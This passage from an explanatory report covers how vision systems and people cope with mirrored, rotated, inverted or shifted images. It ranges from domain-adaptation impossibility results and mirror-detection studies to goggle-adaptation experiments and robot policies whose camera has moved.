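Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved more general results, also by constructing two tasks that no method can tell apart. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. They considered three assumptions that might guarantee success.

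1. Covariate shift, meaning that the same input has the same correct answer in source and target.
2. The source and target inputs have similar distributions.
3. Some classifier in a limited, known set makes few errors on both.

Earlier work had shown that the second and third assumptions together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with only one of those two is insufficient.

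An example with numbers between 0 and 1 shows what can happen without the third assumption. The source inputs are the odd thousandths (0.001, 0.003 and so on), which all have the answer 0, and the target inputs are the even thousandths. Any interval contains almost the same share of each, so a simple classifier can barely distinguish the two distributions. Suppose the target answers are either all 0 or all 1. Both possibilities are consistent with the source labels, because no number is in both sets. A learner's error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so under at least one of them, it has at least an even chance of being wrong on half or more of the target inputs.

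The arrows meet the second assumption perfectly, but they break the first, because the same picture has a different correct answer after mirroring. They also break the third, because a classifier that is wrong on 10% of the old pictures is wrong on 90% of the mirrored ones. The theorem therefore covers a different case, which is in one respect more surprising, because there is no guarantee even when the rule linking inputs to answers never changes.

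Ben-David and colleagues also show that a common correction, giving more weight to the source examples that resemble the target inputs, can increase the error. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the answer 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the answer 1 elsewhere. The classifier can only choose a threshold, answering 1 below it and 0 above it, so the best threshold for the source data is 0.7. If all target inputs lie above 0.9, this classifier answers 0 for all of them, whereas a reweighted one answers 1. For the same unlabelled inputs, reweighting lowers the error from 100% to nearly 0% if the target answers are all 1, but raises it from 0% to nearly 100% if they are all 0.

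*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) is closer to the arrows. It considers test-time adaptation and compares two targets with the same inputs, one with all answers 0 and one with all answers 1. It concludes that unlabelled inputs cannot show how much the rule linking inputs to answers has changed, so one has to make an assumption about the change or check it separately.

The same ambiguity affects methods that learn to translate new pictures into the old encoding by matching the two distributions. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) describes the obstacle as a function that changes individual inputs but not their distribution. The mirror flip is such a function for the arrows. In the paper's example, methods that translate handwritten digits into rotated ones turn a 7 into a rotated picture of a different digit.

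These results describe the worst case and don't establish how often it occurs. Most photographs contain far more than an arrow on a plain box, and their statistics can reveal changes that at first seem impossible to identify.

### Recovering the positions of shuffled pixels

Shuffling a picture's pixels makes it unrecognisable to a person. But if the shuffle is the same for every picture, the pixel statistics across the pictures still contain most of the original layout. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, recovered the layout using the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

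1. For every pair of pixels, they calculated the correlation ρ between the two brightnesses across all pictures.
2. They turned it into a distance, D = √(−log|ρ|). A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.32 and a correlation of 0.1 gives 1.52. They used the absolute value because two pixels with opposite brightness are also likely to be close together, for example on either side of an edge.
3. They linked each pixel to its four nearest neighbours and measured longer distances along these links, since the formula is reliable only for nearby pixels.
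4. They placed the pixels on a plane so that their distances matched the measured ones as well as possible.

The test pictures showed objects on cluttered backgrounds and had 27 × 27 = 729 pixels. The typical position error was 9.25 pixels with 10 pictures, 1.68 with 100 and 1.13 with 2,000. This is a large gain from a modest number of unlabelled pictures, given that 729 pixels can be arranged in more than 10^1,700 ways.

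However, Le Roux and colleagues measured the error after rotating, scaling and mirroring the recovered layout to fit the true one. They had to do this because rotating or mirroring a picture doesn't change the distance between any two pixels. If one knows that the pixels form a square grid, its edges limit the rotations to quarter turns, which leaves the eight possibilities from the arrow example.

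The method also depends on its assumption about neighbouring pixels. In pictures of handwritten digits, pixels near the border hardly vary, so the researchers had to leave them out. After recovering the layout, they did not test whether a frozen classifier would work on the restored pictures. Errors of about a pixel could still blur fine detail.

### Telling mirrored photographs from originals

Choosing between the remaining possibilities requires pictures that differ systematically from their rotated or mirrored versions. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured this for mirroring by training a ResNet-50 to decide whether a photograph was mirrored, using Instagram photographs of people in both original and mirrored form. Guessing would be right half the time.

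| Training photographs | Preparation | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | shrunk | 92% | 57% |
| All | cropped at random | 80% | 59% |
| Without text | cropped at random | 74% | 55% |

The 92% accuracy comes partly from file processing. JPEG divides a picture into small square blocks starting at the top left, so a picture whose width isn't a whole number of blocks has an incomplete block at the right edge. Mirroring moves the incomplete block to the left. Random cropping removes this clue, and accuracy falls to 80%. Other traces of processing survive cropping. Most cameras record only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels, and Lin and colleagues found that this step combined with JPEG leaves a detectable left-right asymmetry even in random noise.

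Such traces can show that someone mirrored a finished file. They would not help if the technician had put a mirror in front of the lens, because the camera would then process the mirrored scene in the usual way.

Text was the strongest clue in the photographs. Without it, the network relied on smartphones, watches (which people usually wear on the left wrist), shirt pockets and the side on which shirts button. Guitars are nearly symmetric, but players usually hold the neck with the left hand. The network reached 81% accuracy on one collection of faces but only 60% on another. The researchers suggest that hair partings and gaze direction contributed to the 81% result.

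The Flickr photographs are more varied, but an accuracy of 55–59% can still be useful. A refitted camera mirrors every picture, so one can take the majority of the network's predictions across many pictures. If the errors are independent and equally common in both directions, 59% accuracy gives the correct majority on 101 pictures about 97% of the time. At 55%, the figure is 84% for 101 pictures and 99.9% for 1,001. Combining predictions would help less with a fixed camera that films the same doorway all day, because the errors would repeat.

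The objection that real images are not symmetric is often correct, and when it is, unlabelled photographs can reveal a mirror flip. Detecting the flip requires old photographs for comparison, or a detector trained on them before the change. An ordinary classifier may not help much, because developers often train classifiers on randomly flipped pictures, which encourages the models to ignore whether an image has been flipped.

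### Which ambiguities remain

Gravity and light from above help identify upside-down pictures, in which the sky is at the bottom and people hang from the ground. They also help identify a quarter turn, which puts the sky at one side. They don't help identify mirroring, because they affect left and right alike.

Other pictures offer no such clue. A human hand differs from its mirror image, but left and right hands are about equally common, so Lin and colleagues expect a hand by itself to reveal little about whether the picture was mirrored. A right hand holding a pencil suggests that it wasn't, because most people are right-handed. A mammogram of a left breast resembles a mirrored one of a right breast. If software mirrored every mammogram and removed the printed markers, a model that had to identify which breast was shown would face much the same problem as the arrow reader, though a model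 that looked for tumours might be barely affected.

Rotated images can be similarly ambiguous. A simple tabletop photographed from directly above looks plausible in any orientation, and a plain 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so the picture alone doesn't show which digit the writer meant.

### How well current models name a rotation

Vision-language models can describe an upside-down living room in detail, but many are poor at identifying how the picture has been rotated. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) selected photographs whose orientation people can recognise and rotated each one counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The model had to choose one of these four angles, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the results for the 50 photographs that people also judged.

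| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-4o with voting | 86% | 88% | 80% | 86% |

People did almost perfectly, so the photographs contain the information that the models fail to use. These errors therefore differ from the arrow reader's. The models had the most trouble telling the two sideways positions apart. In a separate test with only those two, GPT-4o called 507 of 600 pictures counter-clockwise and was right on 48%, no better than guessing.

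The voting in the last row uses what GPT-4o does well. The model receives the picture four times, rotated by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the researchers subtract the added angle from each answer. Suppose the true angle is 270 degrees, and the model recognises upright and upside-down pictures but answers "90" for anything sideways. The four versions are rotated by 270, 0, 90 and 180 degrees, so the model answers 90, 0, 90 and 180. Subtracting the added angles gives 90, 270, 270 and 270, so the majority answer is 270, which is correct. The method requires four calls to the model per picture and a short list of possible angles.

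Other remedies helped less. Captions, depth maps and object outlines brought no consistent improvement. Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%. But on sideways pictures, whenever accuracy rose at 90 degrees it fell at 270 degrees, and vice versa. Niu and colleagues suspect that the image-processing part of such models may not represent the difference between the two rotations well.

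Two results from 2026 point to similar weaknesses, although newer models may do better than those in the table. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether commercial models could tell which way the letter E points on an eye chart. They were accurate when it faced right, as in text, and their errors mostly fell on a single direction. The paper suggests that an uncertain model defaults to the orientation most common in its training pictures. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) reports that turning a picture by 90 or 270 degrees increased a model's error in judging the vertical axis of objects, because the top of the picture no longer matched up in the world.

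### Recognising a change is different from answering correctly

A model can classify an altered picture without recognising the alteration. The SigLIP 2 model mentioned earlier did almost as well on mirrored pictures as on ordinary ones, probably because mirroring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

*On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (2025) tests whether models such as CLIP recognise alterations to pictures. It adds the name of an alteration to a picture's caption, then checks whether the altered picture matches this caption better than the original does. A model could pass this test and still misclassify the altered picture. For the arrows, the model must both notice a reversed word in the background and swap its answer.

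A model that was told about the change would not need to notice it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*. They showed nine open models pictures of short strings and asked what each string would read after a half turn, so that "16", for example, would become "91". A second half turn undoes the first, so this is the same problem as working out what a sign says when an upside-down camera shows "16".

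| Model | Reads the original | Reads the rotated picture | Predicts the rotated reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3% | 96.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3% | 94.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.3% |

The best of the nine models predicted only 6.1% of the rotated readings. Asking the models to work step by step or giving them a general rule for the rotation made no consistent difference. Prediction was much harder than reading even when the models received the strings as text, so image processing isn't the only cause of the difficulty. In Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the internal signals moved towards those for the rotated picture, but the answer still tended towards the original string.

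The prompts asked about an imagined rotation, and a model might do better if it learned that its camera was upside down. The test also used only short strings and fairly small models. If somebody knows that the camera is upside down, a simpler repair is to have a program turn the pictures before the model sees them. The same models then read at least 94% of the strings correctly (middle column of the table).

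## People wearing goggles that invert, displace or negate the image

Anyone who followed one of the warehouse camera's arrows would soon have discovered that the camera was mirrored, which no number of unlabelled pictures could show. People wearing goggles that invert, displace or negate the image get this kind of feedback all day, because they have to walk, eat and write while wearing them. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1890s. Most wearers regained everyday skills, within minutes with some goggles and after weeks with others. It is much less certain that the world ever looked normal to them again, and wearers adapted very little to goggles that swapped light and dark.

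### Stratton's eight days with a rotated view

In 1897 George Stratton, a psychologist at the University of California, described eight days of looking through a brass tube of lenses held against his face by a plaster cast. The lenses rotated his view by 180 degrees, swapping up with down and left with right. The rotation itself lost no information, although the tube narrowed his field of view.

Stratton reported in *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* that by the seventh day his hands seldom moved in the wrong direction, and his feet even less often, but he still misjudged how far to reach. When a friend held out a hand in the lower part of his view, he reached too high, and when he tried to brush a speck off the upper part of a page, he stopped short. He blamed habit, since places in his field of view that had required a long reach now required a short one, and vice versa.

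Movement also changed where he felt his body to be. When he sat still, he often felt his shoulders and back in their old position, which conflicted with what he saw. When he rocked his chair or walked, so that his hands and feet kept passing through his view, most of the conflict disappeared. He also heard sounds, such as the sputtering of the fire and the tapping of his pencil, coming from where he saw their sources.

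Stratton then replaced the lenses with an empty tube. He bumped into chairs he was trying to avoid, hesitated over which hand to use for a door handle, and began to step up onto the stairs almost a foot too early. The room seemed to swing whenever he turned his head, and still did slightly the next morning. He knew the lenses were gone, so these mistakes suggest that he had acquired new habits rather than merely reasoned his way around the rotation.

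He wrote that everything was right side up as long as he vividly felt his body in its new position. When the old feeling of his body returned, he seemed to be looking at the scene from an upside-down body. This is more qualified than the common claim that he saw the world turn upright again. "Upright" here means that what he saw agreed with how his body felt, either because the picture had turned back or because his sense of his body had changed to match it.

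### Kohler's wearers in Innsbruck

Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler began a longer series of goggle experiments at the University of Innsbruck in the 1930s. Between 1947 and 1954, five people there wore a mirror that turned the view upside down for five days to two weeks. Some learned to ski or ride a bicycle while wearing it. Other participants wore prisms that swapped left and right.

Gilinsky (1981), in *Reorganization of Perception*, quotes Kohler's description of a man with reversing spectacles who zigzagged when he tried to walk down the middle of a path. Whenever he drifted to one side, he saw the drift reversed, so his correction took him further off course until the mistake became obvious and he started again.

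Wearers did better if they told themselves to do the opposite of their first impulse and to steer towards obstacles. Working out what was "really" left or right did not help. Wearers quickly regained the ability to cut, file and solder. Kohler attributed this to people having no stored picture of themselves doing these tasks that could conflict with the new view. In a familiar room, wearers moved more easily with their eyes shut.

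After two or three weeks, wearers could walk and reach almost faultlessly, although everything still looked reversed. Kohler maintained that they always came to see correctly in the end, but piece by piece. At one stage, a wearer saw cars driving on the correct side of the road but their number plates in mirror writing. One wearer, Grill, eventually saw even most letters and numbers correctly. When he took the spectacles off, he saw p as q and read half past ten on a clock as half past one.

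Other experiments measured how well wearers recovered a skill, without relying on what they said they saw. In *Postural adaptation to prolonged optical reversal of vision in man*, people with reversed vision tried to stand and walk on wooden rails, the narrower of them 0.75 inches wide. At first they lost their balance so badly that they needed strong safety rails. Their walking recovered gradually, over three to four weeks in the longest case. When one person returned to normal vision after 27 days, the severe loss of control came back.

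Wearing reversing prisms can change even a reflex. When the head turns right, the eyes automatically turn left, which keeps the view steady. If prisms swap left and right, the same eye movement makes the view slide past faster. Gonshor and Melvill Jones (1976), in *Extreme vestibulo-ocular adaptation induced by prolonged optical reversal of vision*, tested this reflex in four adults who wore such prisms for 2 to 27 days. As their title indicates, the reflex adapted strongly. People don't consciously choose these eye movements, so a rule such as "do the opposite" can hardly explain the change.

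### Testing whether the world looked upright

In 1999, researchers in Frankfurt published a study that tested perception separately from skill. Four men, three of them members of the research team, wore inverting goggles for six to ten days. One man's goggles had prisms that rotated the view by 180 degrees, as Stratton's lenses did, and the others' had an Innsbruck-type mirror.

By the third day all four could walk without a stick, and later they cycled and found their way through a crowded department store. Fine movements stayed slow. On the last day, copying an object in toy bricks still took twice as long as it had before the experiment. None of the men ever reported upright vision.

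The researchers also tested what the men saw. In one test, the men judged whether shaded discs looked like bumps or hollows. People normally assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump. Turned upside down, the same disc looks like a hollow. If the goggle wearers' view had righted itself, they should have begun to see bumps again. Three of them kept answering according to the inverted picture. The fourth became inconsistent from the fifth day, when about 75% of his answers fitted the normal orientation.

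A reading test gave a similar result. Half the phrases were printed normally, so they looked inverted through the goggles, and half were printed inverted, so they looked normal. The men got faster at reading the normally printed phrases, but they still read them more slowly than those printed inverted for as long as they wore the goggles.

Brain scans showed which part of the early visual cortex responded to each part of the view. If this map had reversed, almost no points would still have responded to the same region as before. Between about 65% and 86% did, and the researchers attribute the remaining differences to variation between scans.

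The brain probably works out shape from shading at an early stage, so a correction at a later stage could leave the answers to the shading test unchanged. This objection applies less to the reading test. Together, the results make it unlikely that the picture simply flips back within about a week. They don't refute Kohler, because his subjects wearing left-right reversing goggles took two or three weeks to get their movements right and began to see correctly only after that.

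Applied to a vision model, the disputed claim would be that a repair restores the old internal signals. The skills could instead come from new links between unchanged signals and movements, and both repairs could produce the same behaviour.

### Displacing prisms

A wedge-shaped prism moves the whole view sideways without reversing it. People adapt to this much faster. *Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation* describes the usual course of such an experiment. People pointing or throwing at a target miss to one side at first, and the error shrinks substantially within a few attempts. When they take the prisms off, they miss to the other side, and this aftereffect also fades with practice.

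Much of the adaptation may take place in the felt position of the arm. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* points out that practice with one hand usually doesn't carry over to the other. If adapting to the prisms changed how people see direction, both hands should benefit. Monkeys that had lost feeling in the neck and forelimbs adapted faster than normal ones and had larger aftereffects, as expected if the felt position of the arm normally resists the change. In a network, this would be like retraining a layer near the output and leaving the input layers unchanged.

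### Held's claim that only active movement works

The American psychologist Richard Held argued that people adapt by comparing the movements they command with the resulting changes in what they see. From the late 1950s, he tested this by having people look at their own hand through a prism. Some moved the hand themselves, some let an apparatus move it, and some kept it still. They then pointed at targets without seeing the hand, and only those who had moved it themselves had clearly adapted.

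Held and Alan Hein extended the idea to young animals in 1963. They raised kittens in darkness and then put them in pairs inside a striped drum for a few hours a day. One kitten walked about in a harness, and a system of bars carried the other through the same movements in a small gondola, so both saw much the same changing view.

Later, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws to meet an approaching surface and avoided an apparent drop beneath a sheet of glass. Their partners did neither reliably, although they followed moving objects with their eyes. After two days of free movement in a lit room, the partners passed both tests.

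The kittens were learning to use vision for the first time, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about correcting a visual system that already works. It also doesn't show why the carried kittens fell behind. They may have stopped paying attention because nothing that happened to them depended on what they saw. They also had no chance to practise guiding their legs by sight, which is what the tests measured.

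The arm experiments have a related problem, because someone who watches an apparatus swing their hand back and forth without a target never sees the hand miss. If the apparatus had moved the hand toward a visible target and the hand had landed beside it, the person could have learned from the error without making the movement themselves. *A Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Adaptation*, a thesis from Durham University, includes an experiment designed to demonstrate adaptation without active movement. Over the following decades, most researchers in the field appear to have rejected the claim that active movement is necessary. They accepted that it helps a great deal, because it produces much information about what the prism does.

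Vision can also adapt to some distortions while people just watch. Sauer, Wahl and Rifai (2020) note in *Parallel Adaptation to Spatially Distinct Distortions* that it adjusts to pictures skewed uniformly in one direction. In their own experiment, ten people kept their eyes on a fixed target while scenes skewed in opposite directions played on either side of it.

### Why a reversed image makes the usual correction harmful

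People take minutes to adapt to prisms that displace the image and weeks to adapt to prisms that reverse it, even though movement supplies information under both. *Adapting to inversion of the visual field* (Lillicrap, Moreno-Briseño and colleagues, 2013) attributes the difference to how a change in the movement changes the error the person sees.

*The Effect of Spatial Working Memory Deterioration on Strategic Visuomotor Learning* describes an experiment in which people threw balls at a target while looking through each kind of prism. Both kinds made the target appear 40 cm too far to the right, so the thrower had to aim 40 cm further left. The prisms differed in the direction in which the thrower saw the miss.

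Positions to the right of the thrower's midline are positive, and the target is at T = −20 cm. A throw aimed at *u* lands at *u*. The seen error *e* is the distance the thrower sees between the target and the ball, positive if the ball appears to the right of the target.

The displacing prism adds 40 cm to the apparent position of both ball and target, so the shift cancels:

e = (u + 40) − (T + 40) = u − T.

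The reversing prism makes an object at *x* appear at −x, so

e = (−u) − (−T) = −(u − T).

The target appears at +20 cm through either prism, and the first throw lands there, 40 cm to the right of the target's actual position. The thrower sees the ball land 40 cm to the right of the target with the displacing prism, but 40 cm to the left with the reversing prism.

The natural correction is to move the aim against the seen error, say by half of it:

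new aim = u − 0.5e.

The table follows this rule over four throws.

| Throw | Displaced: aim | Displaced: true error | Reversed: aim | Reversed: true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 cm | 40 cm | +20 cm | 40 cm |
| 2 | 0 cm | 20 cm | +40 cm | 60 cm |
| 3 | −10 cm | 10 cm | +70 cm | 90 cm |
| 4 | −15 cm | 5 cm | +115 cm | 135 cm |

The error halves with every throw when the goggles displace the image, but the same correction rule makes it grow by half with every throw when they reverse the image. Kohler's walker likewise made his drift worse by correcting it.

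The displacing and reversing prisms differ in their *sensitivity derivative* ∂e/∂u, the rate at which the seen error changes with the command. It is +1 for the displacing prism and −1 for the reversing one. A real arm has many muscles and moves in several directions, so its derivative is a table with one number for each pair of muscle command and error direction. Abdelghani and Tweed (2010) point out in *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* that these numbers need not be exact. Growth and injury change them constantly, and people usually still perform well if the signs are right, but if the signs are wrong, practice strengthens the commands that it should weaken.

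Reversal therefore requires a change to the correction rule itself. Let *s* be the thrower's estimate of the sensitivity derivative, and write the rule as

new aim = u − 0.5 × s × e.

With s = +1 this is the old rule, and with s = −1 it works for reversed vision. Two throws give enough information to correct *s*. In the reversed case, the aim moved from +20 to +40 and the seen error went from −40 to −60, so the change in error divided by the change in aim is −20/20 = −1. With the displacing prism, the same calculation gives −20/−20 = +1.

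Real throws scatter, so a person would need more than two, and people may revise the estimate only gradually. If *s* falls from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.5, one step per throw, the true error goes from 40 cm to 60, 75, 75, 56 and 28 cm. The error grows while *s* is positive, stays the same when *s* is zero and shrinks when *s* is negative.

### How people learned reversed movements

Lillicrap and colleagues tested two predictions about practice under reversed vision. If the brain's estimates of its sensitivity derivatives were fixed, errors should grow with practice. If the brain relearned them, performance should get worse at first, then improve smoothly and stay good.

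Participants did pointing tasks through displacing and inverting prisms, and some lived with inverted vision for eight days. Their accuracy got worse at first and then improved, which fits relearning and rules out a fixed estimate as the full explanation. But the improvement was uneven, and performance was still unstable after eight days. Lillicrap and colleagues conclude that existing models don't describe the process well, and suspect that it combines automatic learning with deliberate strategies.

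Abdelghani and Tweed obtained cleaner learning with a simpler task. Five people used a joystick to move a cursor to a target on a screen. After 1,000 ordinary trials, the experimenters reversed the cursor's movement, so pushing the joystick forward moved the cursor down and pushing it right moved the cursor left. In every trial, the target jumped sideways while the cursor was moving, so the person had to change course.

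In early reversed trials, people tended to start in the wrong direction and then turn the wrong way when the target jumped. After 3,000 to 4,000 reversed trials over three or four days, all five people started and changed course correctly. Their errors and reaction times no longer differed significantly from those in ordinary trials, although with only five people the test could easily have missed a small difference. In an earlier study, people trained on stationary targets, and their quickest course changes often still went the old way, so practicing with jumps probably matters.

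Two of the five participants never worked out that the cursor was reversed. In another experiment, the cursor's motion was mirrored and rotated by 30 degrees. Participants learned this relation too, although none of them could describe it afterwards. People can therefore correct the sign without knowing a rule, with enough practice.

The joystick learners ended up more reliable than the goggle wearers in Lillicrap and colleagues' study. The joystick learners got about a thousand short trials a day with immediate feedback, and only the link between hand and cursor had changed. Inverting goggles change how wearers see their own bodies and every other object, so habits that work in one situation may not work in the next.

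People can also learn to cope with a changed viewpoint. Nielsen, Došen and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Arm/Hand Coordination with an Altered Visual Input*, had ten people grasp an object while seeing the scene only through a video camera placed in front of, beside or above them. They made large errors and moved slowly. After three days of practice with the front camera alone, their errors had fallen for all three positions. Some of this gain could come from getting used to the equipment, since errors fell even for the two views they had not practised.

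### Anstis's three days with a negative image

Stuart Anstis, a perceptual psychologist in San Diego, spent three days wearing goggles that changed the brightness and colour of objects but not their positions. The goggles showed live video with light and dark swapped and each colour replaced by its complement, so green became purple and yellow became blue. He slept blindfolded and showered in the dark. *The Vision Thing* (Grady, 1993), a magazine report, describes what happened.

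Anstis couldn't recognise celebrities in photographs or read his friends' expressions. He mistook the glint in their eyes for the pupil, so he often misjudged where they were looking. He confused the vertical and horizontal surfaces of sunlit stairs. Cars' shadows looked like white platforms, and the cars looked like toys on top of them. He said only the noise of the traffic kept him from walking in front of cars.

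Anstis adapted very little over the three days. He began to interpret sharp shadows correctly but still misread soft ones. A postdoctoral researcher who wore the goggles for eight days had the same experience. Anstis was surprised, because the picture still contained all the information and the change amounted to reversing the signs in an equation.

A cup in a negative image is in its usual place, so the hand reaches it and the sensitivity derivative is still +1. His goggles therefore did not produce the errors that correct reaching under prisms. Feedback about light and dark is much less direct. A stumble might show that a dark stripe on the stairs was a lit surface, but a misread smile may never lead to a noticeable mistake. He also heard traffic coming, which lets a wearer stay safe without learning to see it properly.

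Anstis suggested that the brain may have built-in assumptions about brightness, for example that shadows are darker than their surroundings and that light comes from above. This would fit the Frankfurt shading test, in which most wearers kept judging bumps and hollows by the inverted picture. But two people and at most eight days are weak evidence for a permanent limit. Kohler's wearers took longer than that to see correctly, and Anstis said he did not know what would have happened in a much longer experiment.

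The Innsbruck experiments suggest that the same active person can adapt to one effect of prisms but not to another. Prisms surround objects with coloured fringes, which wearers stopped seeing after a few days. Prisms can also make areas of different colours seem to lie at different depths, and Gilinsky reports that wearers did not adapt to this at all.

Species also differ in how well they adapt. *Novel visuomotor adaptation paradigm reveals a role of visual cortex* (2026) reports that freely moving mice in prism goggles gradually adapt to a shifted view, while amphibians lack this ability. In experiments published around 1980, surgeons made a larger change by rotating cats' eyes, which rotated everything the animals saw. Neither kittens nor adult cats learned to cope, and within a few days they almost stopped using their vision. Many cells in their visual cortex also stopped responding normally.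 The cats could move about and feel the results of their mistakes, but apparently found it easier to rely on their other senses.

Embodied feedback is therefore not enough by itself. The error has to show what is wrong with the picture, and the learner has to be able to change the part that causes the error. Anstis's case also shows that a system that can act doesn't always do better than one that can't. The small character network of Eastwood and colleagues, which could only classify pictures, recovered almost completely from a similar reversal of light and dark. Its task was far simpler than reading faces, but it also had the saved histograms, which gave it specific information about light and dark that Anstis did not get from three days of walking around.

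## Robots whose camera has moved, and what feedback from action adds

A robot that closes its gripper beside a cup gets much the same evidence of error as a goggle wearer who reaches too high. But the models that control most robots stay frozen, so the robots miss the next cup in the same way. Learning from the miss requires a signal that software can compute and a choice of which parameters to change.

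### Why a moved camera breaks a robot policy

A *policy* is a model that maps a robot's current sensor readings to its next movement. Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the red block", and output commands for the arm and gripper. They learn mostly from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task.

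Suppose a camera looks straight down on a table and each pixel covers 1 mm. In training, a cup at pixel column 300 was always 30 cm from the robot's base, so the policy learned to reach 30 cm when it saw a cup there. Then somebody knocks the camera, and the same cup appears at column 330. The policy reaches 33 cm and misses the cup. A policy that had learned to close the gap between the gripper and the cup in the picture would still succeed, because both have shifted by 30 pixels. But it would fail if the camera turned by 90 degrees, since the gripper would now have to move forward to close a gap that appears to the right in the picture.

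In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much moving the camera lowers robot policies' success rates on simulated tabletop tasks. They moved the fixed camera up to twice as far from the scene, swung it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. The table gives the success rates of eight of the ten policies they tested.

| Policy | Original camera position | Changed camera position |
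|---|---|---|
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fixed camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% |

Fei and colleagues call such changes modest, but that word describes a 2-degree turn better than a 75-degree one. The policies also succeeded less often when the researchers moved the target objects but not the camera. They conclude that the policies had memorised where objects usually are, like the policy that always reached 30 cm for column 300.

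Much of the difference between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT comes from the second camera, which is mounted on the robot's wrist and moves with the gripper. The benchmark doesn't change its position relative to the arm. When the researchers blacked out the fixed camera's images and kept the wrist camera's, three policies still completed between 43.0% and 67.3% of the tasks. A score such as 59.7% may therefore be a poor measure of how well a policy copes with the moved camera. For this reason, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist images in both training and testing, so its scores can't be compared with those in the table.

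Practice in the old setting doesn't seem to help much either. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduces RIPT-VLA, which adds a stage of learning by interaction because demonstrations alone give a policy no feedback from its surroundings. RIPT-VLA's success rate still fell by 39 points, about as much as that of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera.

Even policies that handle other changes well still struggle with moved cameras in 2026. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% over all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus but 60.9% for camera changes, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. A policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranks fourth of fourteen overall but falls to 9.8% when the camera moves. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) attributes this weakness to commands expressed in fixed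 room coordinates, because the same intended action can then require very different numbers. Its policy describes movements in a local frame that depends on the current observation, and reaches 69.7% on the camera tests.

Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting and objects. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on them raised its success under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%, the highest camera score reported here. But the training and test scenes came from the same kind of automated generator, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle changes the generator never makes. Under changes to the arm's starting position, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

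### Repairing the view with one demonstration per task

A much smaller correction can work once the new camera position is known. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, adapted a policy called π0.5 using a single human demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint. Their simplest adapter takes each visual feature *F* that leaves the image encoder and replaces it with

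(1 + γ)F + β.

Each of the 2,048 features has its own γ and β, so training adjusts only 4,096 numbers. A second adapter uses LoRA, described earlier, to add low-rank corrections to the weight matrices inside the image encoder. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks with new camera positions.

| What training changes | Trainable parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 48.5% |
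| Scale and offset of the visual features | about 4,000 | 87.1% |
| Corrections inside the image encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
| Standard LoRA fine-tuning of the policy | 467 million | 90.3% |

On the longest tasks, the small adapter scored 70.0%, compared with 77.5% for corrections inside the encoder. For the largest camera shifts, the encoder corrections still scored 87.9%. The policy had an unmoved wrist camera throughout, which may have made the repair easier.

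Li and colleagues infer that moving the camera damages the model's visual features but leaves its ability to plan movements intact. The results are consistent with this and resemble the gains from tuning early layers on images from a new hospital. But standard LoRA did equally well, so the scores alone don't show which part of the model is impaired. Adapting only the part that generates movements would have been a more direct comparison.

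Their mathematical argument gives less support. It proves that if the adapter brings the new features close to a reference feature vector, the policy's actions will be close to those for that vector. But the reference is the average over all the old images. Setting every γ to −1 and β to the average satisfies the condition perfectly, yet gives the policy the same features whatever the camera shows. The theorem allows this useless solution, though the demonstration rules it out by requiring different movements at different moments.

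The researchers also tested the method on a real arm with five tasks, including stacking blocks and closing a microwave door. They report consistent success, including a 90.7% success rate after adaptation with imperfect demonstrations, but give no figures for individual tasks. A demonstration counts as a label as this report uses the term, and recording one here requires a person with remote-control equipment. The simulated benchmark has 40 tasks, so covering them all from one new viewpoint would take 40 demonstrations.

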